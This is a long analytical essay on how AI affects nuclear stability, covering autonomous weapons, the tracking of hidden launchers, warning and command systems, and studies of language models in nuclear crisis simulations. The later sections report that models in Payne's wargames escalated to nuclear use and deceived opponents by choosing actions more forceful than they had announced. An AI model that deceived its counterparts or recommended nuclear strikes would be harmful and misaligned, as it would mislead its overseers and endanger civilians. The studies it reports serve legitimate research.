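One proposal is to limit autonomy near nuclear forces, for example by banning autonomous weapons from hunting missile submarines or approaching early-warning radars. This would address the danger that conventional attacks, fast or slow, weaken nuclear forces. But a drone that is allowed to attack other submarines has to tell them apart from missile submarines, and neither side can inspect the other's code. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't restrict conventional weapons operating near nuclear forces.

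A state can also limit its own systems, and one cautious side may be enough to stop an exchange from escalating. In the model above, if one side's software fires 1.5 missiles for each one it faces but the other side's fires at most half a missile on average, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. A navy could let its software intercept missiles freely but require an officer's approval for any attack on the ship that fired them. It would lose some time, and an enemy that knew about the limit might try to exploit it, but the limit still seems worthwhile for a country with enough defences to survive the first attack.

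Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. It would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, among other things, that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other. Their navies met regularly to discuss violations. Sixty countries have also endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Rules about software are much harder to check than the 1972 rules, though, because captains could see when another ship broke those. Rules about what a drone may visibly do, such as how close it may come to a warship, would be easier to enforce.

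The newest remedy is a communication channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China announced in September 2026 along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes reported two days later that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. It is unclear whether that would include a naval drone firing by mistake.

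A hotline between governments could not stop an exchange of fire that lasts ten seconds. It would be more useful in the pause afterwards, when one government needs to explain quickly that its weapons malfunctioned. To be convincing, that government might have to hand over records from the weapon, which would reveal how it works. The other side also has to answer the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

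A hotline also can't help a government that doesn't know its information is wrong. In the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst who prepared the report with a language model had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks the episode could have led to human extinction. That is a large extrapolation from a boarding that never took place, but American forces could have entered a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state because of a mistake, even with no autonomous weapon involved and people making decisions at their usual speed. The new channel would have helped only if Washington had asked Beijing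 about the cargo first.

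## First-strike stability: whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces

A crisis is much more dangerous if a government fears losing its nuclear weapons. First-strike stability means that neither side gains by striking the other's nuclear forces first. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes Schelling's version, in which both sides can obliterate each other "no matter who strikes first". If both governments are sure they could retaliate, neither has to fire early.

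### Hardening, hiding and numbers

Governments protect nuclear weapons by putting them in concrete silos, by hiding them, or by building more than an enemy can hit. Attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities is called counterforce. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better technology is making nuclear weapons harder to protect and hide.

Their case is strongest for silos. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief based on their article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, if misses are independent, firing three warheads at each of 200 silos would leave an average of 0.2 silos intact. The country under attack could still launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

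Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, are harder to hit, and crews can move them at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

Submarines are even harder to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this is because the ocean is huge, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines make less noise than the sea around them. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in 2009. Bombers parked in the open have no such protection, as Ukraine's drone attack showed in June 2025.

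### What AI adds to the search

The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software could search them for missile launchers, and it could be trained on the many pictures of launchers China has paraded through Beijing.

There are also many more satellite pictures than before. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares a French imaging satellite from the 1980s, which cost $200 million, with a modern SkySat, which costs less than $5 million and takes far sharper pictures. The 21 SkySats pass over a given place six times a day on average, or about every four hours, in which time a truck driving at 40 km/h can go 160 kilometres. Their owner plans up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the distance to 32 kilometres. These satellites can't see through cloud, but radar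 satellites can. Drones could follow a launcher between passes if they survived the enemy's air defences.

Even a perfect sighting soon goes out of date because, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the attacker still has to send the position to a weapon and wait for it to arrive. During a 30-minute missile flight, a truck moving at 40 km/h could reach any point within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and took ten minutes, the circle would shrink to about 140 square kilometres.

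In published models of such attacks, the attacker typically uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area the truck could have reached. Roads and terrain make that area smaller than a full circle, and AI could shrink it further by predicting where the truck will go. But if the truck drives twice as fast, the circle becomes four times as large.

### A strike on 100 launchers

Take a country with 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one warhead. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, and each one's fate is independent of the others, then

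average number of survivors = 100 × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = p^100

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each outcome is independent, it has about a 1-in-38,000 chance of destroying them all. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it must reduce each launcher's chance of escape to about 1 in 10,000.

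Even a small expected retaliation is a strong deterrent, because few war aims are worth the deaths it would cause. If one warhead on a city kills 500,000 people, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher should expect 500,000 deaths at home. With a 99.9% chance, it should expect 50,000, slightly fewer than the number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' version of this argument, that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

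These figures compare a first strike with peace. A leader in a crisis may instead compare it with being attacked. Let q be the chance that the enemy is about to launch all 100 missiles anyway. If the harm is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, and every surviving launcher fires, striking first causes less expected harm at home when

q > 1 − p

With p at 0.9, the leader would have to think an attack more than 10 per cent likely, but with p at 0.99 that threshold falls to 1 per cent. Better tracking therefore makes a first strike tempting even when the leader fears an attack much less. The other side can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to fear a strike and perhaps to fire first.

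Harm probably isn't proportional to the number of warheads, though, because the first few could destroy the largest cities. If ten warheads did half as much harm as 100, the threshold with p at 0.9 would be about 50 per cent instead of 10. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts are divided on this. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest would still devastate the United States, but the American government has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

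The assumption of independence matters just as much. An attacker's tracking system might have a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 10 per cent chance of failing completely, perhaps because the enemy has found a way to blind the satellites. Each launcher would still have a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, and an average of ten would still survive. But the chance of destroying all 100 would rise from 1 in 38,000 to 90 per cent, which a reckless leader might accept despite the 10 per cent chance that all 100 survive.

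A real strike would fall somewhere between these cases. The attacker would use the same satellites and software against every launcher, so a trick that hid one might hide many, and one breakthrough in tracking could expose them all. Countries can reduce that danger by keeping several kinds of nuclear force, since a method that finds trucks won't find submarines.

### Decoys and deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. In a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) explains two reasons why more data may not reveal everything. First, some of the data will be false, and the searcher needs a theory of what to ignore, which unreliable data can't supply. Second, the computation needed to combine all the data into one accurate picture can grow faster than the available computing power.

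The computing argument is the weaker of the two because, as Lin notes, it applies to the worst case, and an approximate answer may need far less computation. Finding 100 trucks may be much easier than the worst case.

Deception is harder to dismiss. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines". *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review (Karadeniz, 2025), describes them as systems that combine AI-generated deepfakes with false signals and radar deception. Simple decoys can also protect launchers. If a country adds 900 dummy trucks to its 100 launchers, and the attacker's software labels 90 per cent of each kind correctly, the software will miss ten launchers and mistake 90 dummies for real ones. An attacker who trusts the software will leave those ten launchers untouched, even if every warhead hits its target. Firing two warheads at each of the 1,000 vehicles would take 2,000 warheads, more than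 the United States has deployed.

The defender can also test its decoys against its own sensors, and it knows where the real launchers are, which the attacker has to guess. But a decoy that works this year may fail later, because searchers learn too. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together.

### Whether the ocean could become transparent

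AI might find submarines by combining many weak clues, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that radar satellites can sometimes detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds another method, satellite-mounted lasers that could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine.

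Small drones would struggle to follow a submarine for weeks and keep reporting its position, because they have little power and messages travel poorly underwater. Stefanick (2025) also argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that new sensors will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, in waters that their own ships, aircraft and mines can defend. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain there than off an enemy's coast. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

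During parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States never attacked them, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. The episode shows that a hidden fleet can become visible, but it doesn't show what happens when a country's whole arsenal becomes visible. Still, the prospect of more detectable submarines didn't change the median forecast in the 2024 expert survey.

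### A strike that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could practise parts of a disarming strike, for example by tracking launchers during the enemy's exercises, but it couldn't practise the whole strike, and the enemy would behave differently in a crisis. Testing a cyberattack on the enemy's real command network could look like the start of a war. To show that launchers escape less than once in 10,000 attempts, by the one-in-twenty standard used earlier for the yearly risk, the attacker would need about 30,000 successful trials in a row. It could run that many simulations, but they would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the enemy.

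Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. A sensible president wouldn't, and that doubt is probably the best protection against a strike planned in peacetime. It works less well in a crisis, because a leader who expects to be attacked anyway may settle for a strike that destroys most of the enemy's weapons.

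### What a frightened government might do

A government doesn't need proof that an enemy can find its weapons before it starts to worry. It could respond in several ways:

- Build more weapons. With 200 launchers and a 0.99 chance of losing each, the chance that none survives falls from 37 to 13 per cent.
- Send launchers out of their bases and keep them moving, which makes accidents more likely.
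- Plan to launch on warning, despite the risk of a false alarm.
- Let lower-ranking officers launch if they lose contact with the leadership, which makes an unauthorised launch easier.

Some of these steps protect the weapons but make accidental or mistaken use more likely, so they could raise the nuclear risk even if the enemy's tracking never worked. Pimpale expects governments to start taking such steps before anyone has built the systems they fear. Horowitz adds that governments less confident that they could retaliate are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces.

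A government can also be too confident that its nuclear forces are hidden. New satellites and underwater sensors are visible, so it has some time to respond to them. But an enemy can improve its software for analysing existing data without being seen, so the government might not know that its launchers have become easier to find.

### China's buildup

China's nuclear expansion is the most likely case of a country reacting to the fear that its hidden nuclear forces could be found, but the evidence is circumstantial. Lieber and Press predicted in 2017 that better counterforce weapons would make an arms race nearly inevitable, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since then. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035.

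The kinds of weapons China is building are also consistent with this explanation. It has added roughly 300 missile silos, which are visible in satellite images, and the Pentagon believes it is moving toward a launch-on-warning posture. A country that doubted it could keep its missiles hidden might well build more of them and prepare to launch them quickly. But a country might do the same simply because it wanted a larger arsenal, for instance to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

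In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) write that Chinese and Russian analysts follow American counterforce capabilities closely. NIPP (2024), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, rejects the claim that these capabilities drove the two countries' buildups. It argues that China and Russia began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation programme. But that timing doesn't rule out a link, because American weapons and sensors had been improving since long before the programme. Lieber and Press's 2006 model already suggested that an American first strike could destroy Russia's entire arsenal. None of this shows that fear of AI in particular drove China's buildup.

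### A lead in superintelligent AI

The argument is hardest to test for superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the only country with it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by making the ocean transparent, locating every mobile launcher or stopping missiles in flight. That country could also use AI deception to hide its intentions, so the fog Geist describes could help an attacker too.

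Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reads them as saying that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. The capabilities they describe would make such a strike tempting. But they write more about preventive action by countries that are falling behind, which might sabotage the leader's AI project or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The leader might therefore strike because it has the capability, or its rivals might strike to stop it from gaining that capability.

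Pimpale describes a more concrete way to gain such a lead. AI could cut the cost of military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, making huge networks of satellites and interceptors affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. But that would take a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he predicts would only make the two prices equal, and decoys would cost much less than either.

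He also suggests that very accurate, low-yield warheads could keep the death toll of a first strike to tens of thousands, weakening the nuclear taboo. This is more plausible for strikes on silos than on moving trucks, because a low-yield warhead has to explode close to its target, and a truck may have moved since it was located.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a technological lead would easily turn into political control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own. Armies also take years to adopt and test new technology. Lonergan argues that the sabotage strategy has a related problem, because nobody can say in advance which AI system would be decisive, and this makes it hard to threaten a rival clearly over building it.

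These objections are weaker if AI advances very fast. Winter-Levy compares how quickly a country turns AI progress into military advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If the rivals adapt much more slowly, they could be vulnerable for a time. But driving launchers faster or covering roads with netting takes no advanced AI, so a country could start doing both before it knew whether a rival's software could find its launchers.

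## AI in nuclear warning, advice and command

A government that fears that an enemy can find its nuclear weapons may plan to launch them before an attack arrives, which leaves its leader only minutes to decide. AI could affect those minutes by warning of an attack, advising the leader, or launching the weapons. Governments have found it easiest to rule out AI in the launch itself, but a leader who keeps sole control of the launch still depends on the warning and the advice.

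### What a trained system would have done in Petrov's place

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, although the Soviet computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating. That computer followed rules that engineers had written. Developers would instead train a modern system on sensor recordings labelled "attack" or "no attack", adjusting it until its answers matched the labels.

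There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so no recordings of one exist. Developers would have to use data from missile tests, space launches and simulated attacks, and the simulations would be based on the developers' beliefs about how an enemy would strike.

If the system had been in Petrov's place, its output would have depended on those beliefs. If every simulated attack had involved hundreds of missiles, it would probably have classified five as an error, as Petrov did. But it would also have classified a real attack with five missiles as an error, perhaps one aimed at the leadership in Moscow. If the developers had included small attacks to avoid that mistake, the system might well have confirmed the false warning. It would also have needed examples of sunlight reflected towards the satellite to recognise the likely cause of the warning, and the Soviet engineers apparently hadn't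 foreseen that problem.

An AI warning system can also report a confidence level, but trained systems often report high confidence in wrong answers when inputs are unlike anything in their training. Its owners could count its false alarms over the years, but they could never measure how many real attacks it would miss.

Software could do more about false alarms with ordinary causes. In 1995, a program that compared each launch with a list of announced ones could have identified the Norwegian research rocket, if someone had entered Norway's notice. In 1979, a program could have matched the attack on NORAD's screens to a stored exercise.

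### How much a warning proves

Even an accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a missile attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and the system detects every attack but also raises one false alarm a year. An alarm is then about a thousand times as likely to be false as real. If better software cut false alarms to one a century, an alarm would still have a 9 per cent chance of being real.

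Armed forces therefore look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radars later detect the missile itself. Suppose the radar detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing a false attack just after a satellite alarm. With one false satellite alarm a year, the chances are as follows.

| After a satellite alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
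|---|---|
| No radar result yet | 0.1% |
| Radar shows nothing | 0.001% |
| Radar confirms, and its errors are independent | 50% |
| Radar confirms, but a tenth of false satellite alarms also fool it | 1% |

A second sensor adds almost no value if it shares a weakness with the first. AI could create such a weakness if a single program merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, or if developers trained the software for both on the same simulations. The radars showed that the 1979 alarm was false because they didn't depend on the false data on the screens.

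An alarm is also more convincing in a crisis, even though the equipment is no better. If leaders believe there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that day, the same satellite alarm looks about 79 per cent likely to be real.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In a hypothetical timetable, detecting and reporting the launch takes four minutes, officers take eight to assess it and reach the leader, and sending the order and launching missiles in response takes six. That leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If AI halves the officers' eight minutes, the leader has 16. But if the missile comes from a nearby submarine and arrives in ten minutes, the leader has no time to decide, because the other steps take 14 minutes even with AI.

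AI can't speed up some checks. For example, a ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Governments may also use the time AI saves for something other than checking the warning, such as considering more options, and AI may help an enemy attack faster. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), AI can improve strategic warning, but it also speeds up decisions and creates new weaknesses that could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation.

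For a country whose weapons can survive an attack, waiting would give the leader far more time than any improvement in software.

### Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system, but the one that entered service in 1985, called Perimeter, kept a few people in the chain. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. By these accounts it worked roughly like this:

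1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the military high command. If it did, nothing further happened.
4. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker.
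5. If the crew went ahead, they fired special rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. The system needed only sensors and a few fixed rules, not AI.

Yarynich thought the system made nuclear war less likely. A leader who trusts it doesn't have to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and the leader dies. This argument is good as long as the alternative is launching on warning. But the crew in the bunker would have had almost no information of their own, so if they had lost contact for some other reason and the sensors were wrong, they would have had little basis for refusing to launch.

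In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States use AI to build its own version of Perimeter. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond, the same fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

### Automated threats

A government might also automate a launch to make its threats more believable. If one country threatens to use nuclear weapons unless another withdraws its troops, the second country may doubt the threat, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A machine set to launch if the troops stay would remove that doubt, provided the enemy knew about it and believed that nobody could switch it off. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter enemies who didn't know it existed.

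*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how automating nuclear threats with AI could make them more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz had earlier tested the idea in survey experiments, in which British members of parliament and members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia that came with a nuclear threat. An automated threat could seem more credible to participants and make them more willing to back down. Both researchers consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

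The experiments measured how people judged a hypothetical threat. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and worked, which is hard to do with software. And a more effective threat can still make war more likely. Suppose an ordinary threat succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and when it fails the leader carries it out in 5 per cent of cases. The risk of nuclear use is then 2 per cent. An automated threat that succeeds 80 per cent of the time but always leads to a launch when it fails carries a risk of 20 per cent. It would have to succeed 98 per cent of the time to be as safe as the ordinary one, even if the machine never malfunctioned.

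### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't ban AI from warning or advice. The Trump administration has kept this policy. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told the Washington Post in February 2026 that a human in the loop remained the department's policy.

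In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, compare this with a 2022 joint document from Britain, France and the United States, which went further by promising human control over actions critical to informing and executing such a decision.

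SIPRI points out that states also haven't agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means. Perimeter might satisfy most of these promises, since its crew made the final choice, and so might an arrangement that gives a president two minutes to approve a recommendation from software.

### Whether it is enough that leaders keep the decision

Many experts doubt that any leader would let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz argued similarly that leaders in war generally want to control escalation themselves. The argument is strong in ordinary times, because a leader gains nothing from giving up the most important power of the office. But a leader might delegate the decision if they expected to die before giving the order, which was the reason for Perimeter, or if they wanted to make a threat look irreversible.

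Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think this misses the larger danger, which is that today's AI could cause a nuclear war while a leader still makes the decision. It could worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and give decision-makers more information than they can take in.

One such blind spot is psychic numbing, which Slovic has long studied. People often feel less concern for each victim as the number of victims grows. Software that reduces a strike to a success rate and a casualty estimate might worsen this numbing. Consistent with this, Koch and Wells found that people approved of nuclear strikes less after reading a vivid description of the victims. But officers put casualty estimates in tables long before AI, so any additional harm from the software is uncertain.

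Both arguments could be right, because they are about different events. A false report can reach a leader who has kept control of the launch decision. In 2026, a language model's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo led to preparations to intercept the ship, even though people were in charge throughout. False reports reached commanders in 1979 and 1980 without AI, so AI adds to an old risk. It might also reduce that risk if staff used it to look for reasons to doubt a warning.

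Advisers could use AI well before a crisis, too. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI to plan and to predict when equipment needs maintenance. He recommends that governments limit their own use of AI where a mistake would be catastrophic, since other countries' compliance with a treaty would be hard to check. According to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, highly capable AI might help stability most by exploring how crises could unfold. It could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. Its value would depend on how well the models' behaviour in simulated crises matches what people would do.

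### Payne's 21 simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and a cautious young president. The other had a larger army and an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk. Every turn went like this:

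1. Each model assessed the situation, itself and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once, and the side that had chosen the more forceful one gained territory.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A game ended when one side had gained enough territory or time ran out.

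Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

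Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but the models never picked one in about 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. The opponent de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it often went further than announced once it reached the nuclear options. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had announced in games without a deadline. Its opponents came to predict that it would hold back, and it lost every such game against another model.

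GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In 12 of the games, Payne set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. It won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

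The effect was mostly confined to GPT-5.2. The average forcefulness of Claude's and Gemini's actions barely changed. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the players learned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the instructions added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

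### What the 95 per cent counts

Many reports on the study quoted the figure of 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. Payne gives this figure for two results. The first is that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The second is that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical nuclear use. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, used the second.

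Even the second figure may include games without a nuclear strike. It counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats, one to destroy cities and one described as a final warning. A side that made such a threat without firing anything would count as having used tactical weapons. The true share of games with a nuclear strike could therefore be lower than 95 per cent, but not higher.

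Payne also built accidents into the game, and these caused some of the strikes. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more forceful, which could turn a threat into a nuclear strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only escalate, and that there were 46 of them in 21 games.

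Only one of the three all-out strikes in the tournament was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent enemy attack. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited nuclear strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Payne says this clearly in the main text, though some of his footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

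Because of the accidents, the table overstates GPT-5.2's readiness to destroy cities. The main result still holds, because a model that chooses several nuclear strikes has already used nuclear weapons.

### A benchmark with much lower figures

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models single questions instead of running a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was seeking advice and asked each model every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

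In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

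The answers also depended on the country. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

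The models were not very consistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once, but not every time. An officer could therefore ask a model the same question repeatedly and show a superior only an answer that recommended a nuclear option. If a model gives such an answer one time in ten, an officer who asks five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one.

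### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's figure is the share of games with nuclear use, while the benchmark's is the share of choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, and the choices were independent, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. To reach 95 per cent of games, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. That is close to the figure in the LessWrong post, which reports that no more than 11 per cent of any model's actions were at the tactical level or above.

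The remaining difference is about fivefold. The rules of the game probably explain much of it, since the benchmark doesn't reward any answer. In the game, forceful actions gained territory, territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths carried no penalty. A threat to destroy cities also gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted to gain more from such a threat had a reason to fire a small nuclear weapon first.

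Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the incentive to launch as strong as possible. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, that launching would win immediately and that the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

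GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Experiment | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game of 12 to 20 turns at most | 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last move, where launching always wins | 93–100% of answers |

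Payne's figures here include the highest threats. Even so, GPT-5.2's results range from almost never to almost always, so no single percentage can describe how ready the model is to use nuclear weapons.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) changed the goal directly. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words, and they avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the free choice of moves made their first results so much calmer than Payne's.

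Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training texts. The classic writings on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few explain how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the internet. This may well explain why the models' arguments sound like Cold War strategy, but not why the same model behaves so differently from one experiment to the next.

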